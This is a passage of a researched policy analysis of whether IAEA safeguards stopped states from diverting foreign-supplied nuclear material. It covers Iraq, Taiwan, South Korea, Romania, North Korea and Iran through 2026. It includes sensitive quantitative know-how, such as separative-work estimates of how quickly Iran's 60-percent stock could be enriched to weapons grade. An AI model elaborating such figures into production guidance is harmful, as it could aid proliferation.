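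The inspections also uncovered small-scale misuse of the Soviet reactor. Iraqi scientists filled a display model of a fuel bundle with undeclared uranium, irradiated it and separated about 3 grams of plutonium. They obtained another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from inspection. The total is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, but the misuse took place in a supplied and inspected reactor, and routine visits did not detect it.

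### Did inspection hold Iraq back?

On one reading, safeguards deterred Iraq from touching the fuel until it had decided to defy the world openly. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) offers some support for this. If Iraq had always meant to use the fuel for a bomb by 1991, it should have started work on a suitable missile long before August 1990, and it apparently had not. The IAEA found this consistent with Iraq having planned the diversion only as part of the crash program.

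The Italian uranium supports the same conclusion. The IAEA estimated that feeding it into Tarmiya could have brought the first 15 kg of HEU forward by a year, and Albright describes a 1987 Iraqi study that strongly implied this was the plan. Yet Iraq left the Italian uranium alone and sought unsafeguarded low-enriched uranium abroad, without success. This is a fairly clear case of displacement, because Iraq already had the material it wanted and tried to get more of it free of inspections.

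The restraint has other explanations. The research fuel would have been enough for one weapon, and Iraq wanted a small arsenal before it tested anything. The Italian uranium was of little use until Tarmiya worked properly, which it never did. If Jaffar was telling the truth, Israeli bombing rather than inspections had pushed Iraq into secret enrichment.

The other reading is that war, rather than inspection, stopped the diversion, and this is hard to dispute for the last months of 1990. Iraq was already under a trade embargo and facing a war, so exposure by the IAEA would have made its situation little worse. Its planners could easily schedule their work around the inspections because the timetable was predictable. Nothing the agency did after its November visit hindered them.

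The next inspection, due in May 1991, would probably have detected the diversion, because dozens of fuel elements would have been missing. On its original six-month schedule, Iraq would have had a bomb by then. At Iraq's actual pace, the IAEA might have had a few months' warning, if Iraq still let inspectors in.

Inspection probably discouraged Iraq from using the fuel in the 1980s, when Iraq had trade and a larger secret program to protect, but it failed to do so once Iraq had less to lose. If Kamel did withhold permission in January, nobody has explained why. Albright reports a suspicion, which Iraq denied, that parts of the crash program continued after the war until the inspectors arrived in May 1991. If so, inspection did end that work, but these inspectors had powers that Iraq had accepted under duress after its defeat.

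### New rules for inspectors and suppliers

Iraq was an NPT member in apparently good standing while it built a secret enrichment industry. In February 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections. The agency tried to use that power in North Korea a year later, and North Korea responded by announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. In November 1993 the head of the IAEA told the UN General Assembly that the agency had to get better at detecting undeclared material and plants.

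The longer-term answer was the Additional Protocol. The board approved the model text in May 1997, according to the IAEA's *Statement To The Fifty-second Session Of The United Nations General Assembly*. A state that adopts it must tell the agency about its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can go anywhere on those sites with a day's notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on site. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of nuclear work.

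These rights would have given inspectors access to the rest of Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, since Iraq did not describe it as a nuclear site and the IAEA would have needed a reason to go there. The protocol is also voluntary. Iraq signed it in 2008 and ratified it in 2012, according to NTI.

Even much stronger inspection powers leave gaps. By October 1997 the IAEA had carried out more than 1,000 monitoring inspections in Iraq, most of them unannounced, and had detected no banned activity. But it warned in a report that month that it could not guarantee it would detect a small set of centrifuges or weapons research done on computers. It said that how much of that uncertainty to accept was a political judgment.

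Suppliers also changed their rules in April 1992, when the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell reactors, fuel and the other items on their common list only to recognized nuclear-weapon states and states that accepted comprehensive safeguards. Contracts already signed were exempt. The rule was aimed at buyers like India and Pakistan. It would not have affected Iraq, which had already accepted comprehensive safeguards.

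That year the group also agreed to control a second list of equipment and materials that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as certain machine tools and high-strength steel. These controls suited the Iraqi case better, but even they might not have stopped some of Iraq's most important purchases. According to Davis and Kay, Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for its magnets from Europe as rough castings, to specifications that would not look suspicious, and then finished them in its own workshops.

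## Taiwan, South Korea and Romania: suspected and small-scale misuse of supplied reactors

Iraq's misuse of its Soviet reactor yielded a few grams of plutonium, and routine inspections missed it. South Korea and Romania did something similar in the 1980s, with even smaller yields. Taiwan's case is more serious because it had an inspected Canadian reactor that could make enough plutonium for two bombs a year, and it repeatedly tried to acquire a plant to separate that plutonium. Nobody has shown that it extracted any for a weapon.

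### Taiwan's Canadian reactor

Canada sold Taiwan the Taiwan Research Reactor in the late 1960s. It was the same model as CIRUS, used American heavy water, and stood at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the military controlled. Unlike CIRUS, it was under IAEA inspection, though the legal basis was unusual. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but lost China's seat at the United Nations a year later. According to NTI, the IAEA has since carried out inspections in Taiwan under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

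In 1967, before the reactor arrived, Taiwan's defense ministry proposed a program to make plutonium for weapons. The physicist Wu Ta-you, who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, argued against it. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1997), a summary of research by Albright and a colleague, credits Wu with persuading Chiang to drop the plan. If so, the effect did not last. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified records, includes an American intelligence estimate from November 1972. It concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but would probably not go on to do so because that would risk its ties with the United States.

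Taiwan lacked a reprocessing plant. In October 1973 American officials learned that it had approached Belgian and French companies about buying one. They sent a team to warn that American nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Taiwan's foreign minister told them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

### The discoveries of 1976 and 1977

In mid-1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was again trying to buy reprocessing technology. Rudolph Rometsch, the head of the IAEA's safeguards division, was inspecting the reactor at about the same time, and what he saw made him suspect secret reprocessing work at INER. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". By January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

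Soon afterwards an inspector, probably from the IAEA, told an American official that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit port that safeguards did not cover, so someone could have taken used fuel out unseen. The inspectors had found no diversion, and they blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation for the gap.

On 26 March 1977 the State Department, wanting more than another pledge, told its ambassador to demand that Taiwan suspend operation of the reactor, transfer all its plutonium to the United States, and stop any work that could lead to weapons material. Taiwan also had to place every present and future nuclear plant under its nuclear agreement with Washington. The plutonium included a small amount, already separated, that the United States had supplied for experiments.

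Taiwan accepted on 12 April with one minor reservation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Taiwan closed INER's "hot laboratory", where staff could handle highly radioactive material behind shielding, and ended a heavy-water reactor project. Most INER staff believed the research reactor had stopped for routine maintenance. American scientists from Los Alamos then scanned every fuel element in its core, NTI reports.

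Taiwan got permission to restart the reactor on conditions that included limits on its research. In a December 1977 message, the U.S. State Department allowed INER to do conceptual work on a new heavy-water reactor, but nothing further until both governments had agreed on a design approach that limited the weapons risk.

Even so, Washington confronted Taiwan again in 1978. An American team had found signs that a military research institute might be running a secret uranium enrichment program, and Washington was also worried about laser enrichment research. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, that such research had raised "the most serious doubts" about continuing nuclear exports, according to the U.S. State Department. Vance mentioned a pending license for equipment for Taiwan's power reactors. Chiang complained to the ambassador that Washington treated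 Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he gave the assurances it wanted. A State Department intelligence briefing at about that time found no evidence of a weapons program or an attempt to make weapons material.

### The 1988 shutdown

Taiwan either continued or resumed its nuclear weapons work in the 1980s. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to reach the point where it could produce nuclear weapons within three to six months, the longest the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. INER worked on weapon design with computer simulations and high explosives, which the IAEA could not detect through its accounting of nuclear material. Taiwan also began building a fairly large, secret plant to separate plutonium from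 the research reactor's fuel.

But INER's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was a CIA source. He later said that the agency first contacted him in 1982, according to the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. In January 1988 he and his family left for the United States. American officials visited INER soon afterwards and found a hot cell, a shielded room in which staff could have separated plutonium, but concluded that Taiwan had not yet separated any. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell, shut down the research reactor and sign another renunciation of nuclear weapons research. Fifty trucks filled the unfinished separation plant with concrete.

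NTI also reports that IAEA inspectors found fuel rods missing from one of Taiwan's nuclear power facilities. That would be much more serious, but Burr's account of the 1988 episode mentions only the hot cell.

Taiwan kept seeking reprocessing technology after promising to stop, the fuel pond had an unmonitored exit, and Taiwan later began building a separation plant. The record does not establish that any fuel left the reactor site for a weapons program. Whether Taiwan ever separated plutonium is disputed. In October 2004 the Associated Press reported that IAEA samples pointed to separation experiments that continued until the mid-1980s. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council told the Taipei Times (2004) that it had done plutonium-related experiments only for nuclear power and had abandoned them in the late 1970s. An American official cautioned that the experiments might date from the 1970s, according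 to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan*.

### Why Taiwan gave way

Taiwan gave in to American pressure to stop because it depended on the United States for reactor fuel and military protection. It was expecting to lose American diplomatic recognition and could not risk losing its nuclear fuel supply as well. Inspectors and spies told Washington what to object to, but they could not make Taiwan stop. The United States had similar evidence about Pakistan, which refused to give in.

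This leverage worked only on activities that the Americans knew about. Taiwan gave assurances in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and was still building a separation plant a decade later. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA did much of the detective work in the 1970s. In the 1980s the decisive information came from a human source. Taiwan's case supports the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 judgment that the IAEA's chances of finding undeclared work would depend heavily on states sharing their intelligence.

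Taiwan apparently meant to use the inspected reactor's fuel, as Iraq did in 1990, and it kept the separation plant secret. Inspection seems to have pushed Pakistan toward an uninspected reactor at Khushab, but it did not push Taiwan toward one. If the separation plant had opened, Taiwan could have diverted enough material for weapons. This near miss qualifies the claim about supplier safeguards more than anything South Korea or Romania did.

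### South Korea's unreported experiments

South Korea also had a weapons program in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*. It accepted comprehensive safeguards in November 1975. Nearly all the experiments it disclosed in 2004 took place after it had supposedly given up on weapons.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) irradiated a small fuel assembly in an American-designed TRIGA research reactor in Seoul between July and December 1981. The assembly contained 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. South Korea told the IAEA about the irradiation, but not that the scientists dissolved the assembly in April and May 1982 and tried to extract its plutonium.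 An official inventory dated 31 May still listed the assembly as being in the reactor, and in 1983 South Korea wrote it off as discarded and never irradiated.

The assembly had contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium. South Korea believed that the solution it obtained held less than 40 milligrams, though some accounts give 0.7 grams as the amount separated. South Korea had misused an inspected reactor site and made false reports to cover it.

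South Korea's uranium work was undeclared and home-built, apart from foreign help with its laser technology, and it did not involve a supplied reactor. In early 2000, KAERI used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of 10 percent uranium-235, with some reaching 77 percent. The feed came from about 154 kg of natural uranium metal that South Korea had made in the 1980s without reporting it. Between 1979 and 1981, scientists had also tested a chemical enrichment method, which barely raised the uranium-235 level above that of natural uranium.

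The IAEA took more than six years to get an admission from South Korea about the plutonium. In November 1997 its inspectors found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the shielded cells at the Seoul reactor. The technique was fairly new to them, so they were cautious and did not raise the matter with South Korea until December 1999, when it admitted nothing. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea made the admission in March 2004.

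South Korea was no more forthcoming about the lasers. It refused requests to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004, with the Additional Protocol newly in force, it let inspectors in but would not let them take samples, and it still said the program used no nuclear material. On 23 August, in its first declaration under the protocol, it acknowledged that the program had used nuclear material.

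South Korea's government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. KAERI told the science ministry about the laser experiments only in June 2004, apparently because it thought it could hide such a small amount, according to Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. A diplomatic source in Vienna doubted the government's account, citing the 14 scientists involved, the expensive equipment and the earlier deception, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA*. The officials who turned inspectors away in 2002 and 2003 may only have been repeating what KAERI had told them, but the state was still responsible for the reports it sent to Vienna.

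### Romania's 100 milligrams

Romania joined the NPT in 1970, but its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, pursued a secret weapons program. In December 1985, Romanian scientists separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium from irradiated research-reactor fuel, according to FAS's *Romania Special Weapons*. Romania had highly enriched reactor fuel from both the United States and the Soviet Union, so the irradiated fuel was very probably foreign-supplied.

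The experiment became known because Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989. On 29 April 1992 the new government told the IAEA what it had discovered and asked for a special inspection. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reproduces a letter from Hans Blix, the agency's head, describing the outcome. Inspectors confirmed the experiment, and the IAEA's board thanked Romania for its candor but reported the violation to the Security Council "for information purposes". The United States had stopped supplying HEU for one of Romania's reactors in the late 1980s because it feared diversion, but there is no sign that anyone outside Romania knew of the plutonium.

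The board treated South Korea more gently. In November 2004 it called the failure to report "of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and did not refer the case to the Security Council (IAEA, 2004). Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, disagreed with that decision in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He argued that South Korea had plainly violated its agreement and that politics had influenced the board. At the time, the board had not yet formally found Iran in violation for much worse conduct, and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's weapons. The Romanian precedent supports him, because Romania had volunteered its information while South Korea had denied the experiments for years. A report to the council also need not lead to any penalty. The IAEA reported in 2008 that it had no remaining concerns about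 South Korea.

### Small amounts and long delays

The table uses the significant quantities for plutonium (8 kg) and for uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (75 kg). The low-enriched figure applies because the uranium enriched by laser averaged only 10 percent uranium-235.

| Activity | Amount | Share of a significant quantity | When | Years until it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, plutonium made in the assembly | 0.7 g | about 1/11,000 | 1981 | 16 to the first traces, 22 to the admission |
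| South Korea, plutonium separated | under 0.04 g | less than 1/200,000 | 1982 | 15 to the first traces, 22 to the admission |
| South Korea, laser enrichment | 0.2 g of uranium, with about 0.02 g of uranium-235 | about 1/3,700,000 | 2000 | 4 |
| South Korea, chemical enrichment | 700 g of natural uranium oxide used, with about 4 g of uranium-235 | about 1/17,000 | 1979–81 | 23 or more |
| South Korea, uranium metal | 154 kg, with about 1.1 kg of uranium-235 | about 1/70 | 1980s | about 15 to 24 |
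| Romania, plutonium separated | about 0.1 g | about 1/80,000 | 1985 | 6 |
| Taiwan, suspected plutonium separation | none established | unknown | 1970s or early 1980s | about 20 to 30, if it happened |

A system designed to detect missing kilograms could not be expected to detect these amounts. South Korea also could not have made a bomb by secretly repeating its experiment, because at the same yield, 8 kg of plutonium would have required about 29 tons of uranium, or more than 11,000 such assemblies, even if the scientists had recovered every gram.

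The small size of the violations does not excuse all of the delay, though. The South Korean assembly was in the IAEA's records, and an inspector who looked for it in the reactor in June 1982 would have found it missing. Nobody had much reason to look, since 2.5 kg of depleted uranium hardly matters for a weapon. The violation was important because South Korea was learning to separate plutonium and lying about it.

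Environmental sampling has since made such work easier to detect, because particles remain in a room long after an experiment. Two particles were enough to start the South Korean inquiry 15 years later. But inspectors need access to the right room, and South Korea kept them from sampling its laser center for well over a year. Sampling is also better at detecting that work took place than at measuring how much material was involved. South Korea had dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had made.

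More small violations have probably gone undetected. According to Goldschmidt, Egypt failed to report irradiating and dissolving small amounts of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003, and also failed to report other material and facilities. In November 2004 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board that more past failures to report would probably surface.

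## North Korea and Iran: inspected imports beside home-built production

North Korea and Iran joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards, as Iraq had. Both ran foreign-supplied reactors under inspection, but North Korea made its weapons plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, and Iran made its highly enriched uranium in its own centrifuge plants. Inspectors watched much of this production for years, until the two governments withdrew their consent.

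### A Soviet reactor and a home-built one

The Soviet Union supplied North Korea's first reactor, the IRT-2000, which started up at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in 1965. It was a small research reactor of the same family as Iraq's, and North Korea later raised its output from 2 megawatts to 8. The Soviet Union also supplied the fuel, some of it enriched to 80 percent. The IAEA had no role there until North Korea signed an item-specific agreement in July 1977.

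North Korea has admitted to separating plutonium from this reactor's fuel once. In 1992 it told the IAEA that its scientists had extracted about 300 milligrams in 1975, less than a twenty-thousandth of a significant quantity. The inspection agreement came two years after the extraction, so the supplied reactor was uninspected at the time. Some outside analysts suspect that operators later irradiated natural uranium in the core to make more plutonium. This might have yielded a few kilograms over the reactor's life, but nobody has published evidence that it happened.

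The weapons plutonium came from a second reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea began building around 1980 and began operating in 1986. It had a nominal output of 5 megawatts electric and about 25 megawatts thermal. It ran on natural uranium, used graphite in place of heavy water, and broadly followed the public design of Britain's Calder Hall reactors of the 1950s. North Korea had its own uranium ore and could make its own graphite, so it did not need a seller who might have asked for inspections. By the rule of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, 300 days at full power each year would produce 7.5 kg, nearly a significant quantity. North Korea also built a large reprocessing plant nearby, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

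North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for selling it power reactors. The treaty allows 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors, but its condition led to inspections in 1992 of home-built plants that no supplier had any right to inspect.

### The 1992 discrepancy

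In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea listed about 90 grams of plutonium, all of which it said it had separated in a single run in 1990 from a few damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant's sealed work boxes to collect particles.

The particles could be dated. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so the clock restarts at zero with each separation. If t is the number of years since then, the ratio of the two is:

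americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This comes to about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The IAEA found particles of several ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991; a single run would have left particles of only one age. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented, so there had to be other plutonium somewhere that matched the waste.

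The analysis showed that the declaration was false, but the IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two weapons, assuming that North Korea had replaced much of the reactor's fuel during a shutdown of about 70 days in 1989. Satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden waste from the earlier runs, and the IAEA asked to visit them. This request for a special inspection prompted North Korea to announce its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

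Inspectors could also have settled the question by measuring selected used fuel rods from known positions in the core to work out whether the fuel had been there since 1986. In May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded all of its roughly 8,000 rods without letting the IAEA select and set aside the ones it needed, which destroyed most of that evidence.

The IAEA still did much better here than it had in Iraq. With a few months of access, it used dust samples to show that North Korea had made a false declaration about a plant that had no foreign supplier and had never been inspected before.

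### From the freeze to the 2006 test

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction in return for fuel oil and two light-water power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze, and the 8,000 rods went into sealed cans in a pond, where North Korea left them for eight years. By most outside estimates, the rods contained roughly 25 kg of plutonium, or three significant quantities.

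The deal put off any accounting for the 1992 discrepancy until the new reactors were well advanced. It collapsed before they reached that stage, after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of running a secret uranium enrichment program and the fuel oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea broke the seals, covered the cameras and told the inspectors to leave. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already used up all but one day of the treaty's three months' notice in 1993.

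North Korea said it had reprocessed the rods by mid-2003. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited in January 2004 and found the storage pond empty. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, less than four years after the inspectors left. The yield was under a kiloton, and American officials concluded that the device had used plutonium.

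That plutonium did not come from any supplier's goods, except perhaps for an unproven contribution from the Soviet reactor. The World Nuclear Association's phrase "no obvious diversion" therefore holds for North Korea's imports, but it is too favorable a description of the wider record. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted none of the material it was obliged to place under inspection, and the question remains unresolved.

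### Bushehr and its Russian fuel

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but the IAEA concluded in 2015 that the country had run a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives before the end of 2003. Iran is therefore one of the countries whose treatment of inspected supplies helps show whether safeguards prevented diversion.

Iran's largest nuclear import is the Bushehr power station on the Persian Gulf coast. A West German company began building it in 1975 and left after the 1979 revolution. Iraqi aircraft later bombed the unfinished buildings. Russia agreed in 1995 to complete one reactor of about 1,000 megawatts, which began supplying electricity in 2011. Russia also supplies the fuel, and a 2005 agreement requires Iran to send the used fuel back.

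A reactor of that size produces about 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 significant quantities. Because the fuel stays in the reactor for so long, the plutonium is harder to use in a weapon, but it is still usable. The return clause goes further than inspection because it removes the plutonium from the country instead of only checking that it is still there. But used fuel has to cool in a pond for years before it can be moved, so Iran always has some.

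No public evidence shows that Iran has diverted fuel from Bushehr. As with Israel's inspected reactor at Soreq, this is modest evidence that safeguards worked, because Iran has no known plant that could reprocess the fuel, and by the time Bushehr was running it had centrifuges that could make weapons material more easily.

### Chinese uranium and the Tehran reactor

The record of Iran's smaller imports is worse. In 1991 China sold Iran about 1.8 metric tons of natural uranium compounds: 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, and 400 kg each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to report the import, but it did not do so until 2003, when it said it had thought the quantity too small to declare. The shipment contained about 1.3 tons of uranium, including 9.5 kg of uranium-235, roughly an eighth of a significant quantity.

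Iranian scientists used this uranium in several undeclared experiments. They turned most of the tetrafluoride into metal, which had little obvious use in Iran's civil program. Between 1999 and 2002 they fed 1.9 kg of the hexafluoride into test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. When inspectors noticed the missing gas, Iran blamed leaking valves. Iran renovated the workshop before letting anyone take environmental samples, but the samples still showed traces of enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted to the tests.

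This is a counterexample to the claim that states leave supplied material alone once it comes under safeguards. Iran took foreign uranium that it was bound to declare and used it to develop the technology that later produced its HEU. The weakness was in reporting, since the inspectors had never heard of the uranium. China had not yet joined the NPT and did not report the sale, and the IAEA had no independent means of learning about it, just as it had none for the Brazilian uranium that went to Iraq. The episode does not count as diversion in the usual sense because Iran never declared the uranium.

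Iran also misused a supplied reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. The United States had provided the 5-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor, which started operating in 1967. From 1988 Iranian scientists irradiated about 7 kg of undeclared uranium oxide in it and dissolved roughly 3 kg of the oxide to extract plutonium. Iran first said they had extracted a few hundred micrograms, but the IAEA calculated that the amount was closer to 100 milligrams, about what Romania had separated in 1985. Inspectors visited the reactor throughout and did not detect the work.

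The laboratories involved are still in use. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, lists one of them among three Tehran sites where the agency cannot confirm whether reprocessing is going on.

### Enrichment under inspection

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, while it was under construction. Iran may not have broken a rule by keeping the construction secret, because the reporting rule that then applied to it required a state to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build. It stopped applying the stricter rule in 2007. In 2009 it revealed another plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, shortly before the United States, Britain and France announced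 that they knew about it. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the stricter rule on its own, which made Fordow an undeclared facility until Iran revealed it.

No government sold Iran these plants, but like Pakistan's, they were not entirely home-built. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network, and the designs derived from those he had taken from Urenco. Iran also imported some of its natural uranium, buying a large stock of concentrate from South Africa decades earlier and receiving more natural uranium from Russia under the 2015 nuclear agreement. But no one supplied the HEU, which Iran produced in its own enrichment plants.

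Iran enriched uranium largely in the open. After 2003 inspectors regularly visited Natanz, and later Fordow, and measured the enriched uranium produced there. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so a member may make highly enriched uranium as long as it declares the material. UN Security Council resolutions did order Iran to suspend enrichment, but it refused. Iran justified its first large increase in enrichment level by citing the needs of an imported reactor. In 2009 the Tehran reactor was running short of its 20 percent enriched fuel, and talks on a foreign replacement failed. Iran began enriching to nearly 20 percent in February 2010.

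The 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and gave inspectors much wider access, including under the Additional Protocol. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and the stricter rule on new plants, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. That April Iran began enriching to 60 percent. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, so for four years they kept good accounts of the uranium while knowing less and less about how many centrifuges Iran had.

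### The stock in June 2025

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, of which the agency had directly verified 432.9 kg. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20 percent and more than 8 tons enriched to lower levels, all in the form of hexafluoride. It is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60 percent.

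The 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities. The news agency JNS reports that the IAEA estimates this could be enough for 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Little enrichment would be left to do. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For P kg of product, F kg of feed and T kg of waste, the work is:

work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

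The lowercase letters are the uranium-235 fractions in each. One significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment is about 28 kg of uranium. Producing it from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3 percent uranium-235, would take about 5,400 separative work units. Producing it from about 49 kg of Iran's 60 percent stock, with waste at 20 percent, would take about 62. Iran had therefore done nearly 99 percent of the work while the material was under inspection. If an advanced centrifuge produces about 5 units a year, one cascade of 174 centrifuges could do the rest in under a month.

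### What inspectors have been able to see since

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because for six years it had failed to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. American aircraft joined the bombing on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

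Access since then has come and gone, though never to a site that the strikes damaged:

| Date | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Nowhere, as the IAEA withdrew them for their safety |
| By November 2025 | Many undamaged sites |
| From 28 February 2026 | Nowhere, after new American and Israeli attacks |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Bushehr only |
| Rest of June to early September 2026 | Nowhere |
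| September 2026 | Bushehr only |

The November 2025 entry is based on a statement to the board by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). That September, he had signed an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites, including those that had been bombed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran took no steps to carry it out. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board adopted a resolution asking for a full account of the uranium.

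Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where the 60 percent uranium is. Iran had stored HEU in a tunnel complex at Isfahan before the strikes, and the Arms Control Association thinks the 60 percent stock probably survived the bombing. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images and asked to inspect, but Iran refused. In March Grossi said the agency believed a significant share of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). That belief is based on satellite images and is much less precise than the earlier accounts, which were accurate to within a few kilograms.

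Diplomacy has not changed much. In June 2026, after the United States and Iran signed a peace memorandum, Grossi said inspections would go ahead. Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reports that a senior Iranian diplomat ruled out access to the bombed sites until there was a final deal and Washington had acted to end all sanctions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany then moved to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Their joint statement that September, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), recounts how the board had put off this step several times since June 2025. The board approved the referral, the first for Iran in 20 years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The council was already receiving the agency's reports on Iran,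 so the referral has had little practical effect so far.

By 13 November 2026 the IAEA had told its members that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material in Iran. That is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. Six days later, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the four Western powers had accused Iran of stonewalling and said no technical reason kept inspectors out.

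Iran's argument deserves some weight. On 2 February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under attack and the threat of more, and on 28 February the attacks resumed. Grossi has insisted that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and the agency calls the situation unprecedented, but it also says Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The bombing contributed to the agency's loss of knowledge by interrupting inspections, and Iran's refusals have prolonged that loss long after inspectors were ready to return.

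### What a state keeps when inspectors leave

In 1990, Iraq planned to seize its fuel after one inspection and finish the work before the next. North Korea avoided that time limit by sending the inspectors home, and then reprocessed fuel they had been guarding for eight years. Comprehensive safeguards allow a member to build enrichment and reprocessing plants, learn to run them and accumulate material, provided it declares everything. If it then leaves the NPT, it keeps the plants, the expertise and the material.

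Inspection still helped in both countries. Together with American fuel oil, it kept North Korea's fuel rods out of the reprocessing plant from 1994 to 2002. In Iran, it gave other governments an exact, public measure of how far enrichment had gone. Those governments decided for themselves how to respond to the warning, and two of them used force.

A supplier keeps some influence after a sale, particularly if the buyer still needs fuel. This may help explain why Bushehr, which Russia still fuels, is the only Iranian plant that inspectors have been able to visit since February 2026. The lack of damage at Bushehr cannot be the whole explanation, because Iran has also kept inspectors out of most of the 13 declared facilities that the IAEA lists as having escaped the June 2025 strikes. One of these closed facilities is the Tehran reactor, which was also imported, but the United States stopped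 supplying it decades ago. This is only weak evidence of supplier influence, because it is one case and the IAEA has not explained Iran's choice. The enrichment plants have no supplier that could withhold anything.

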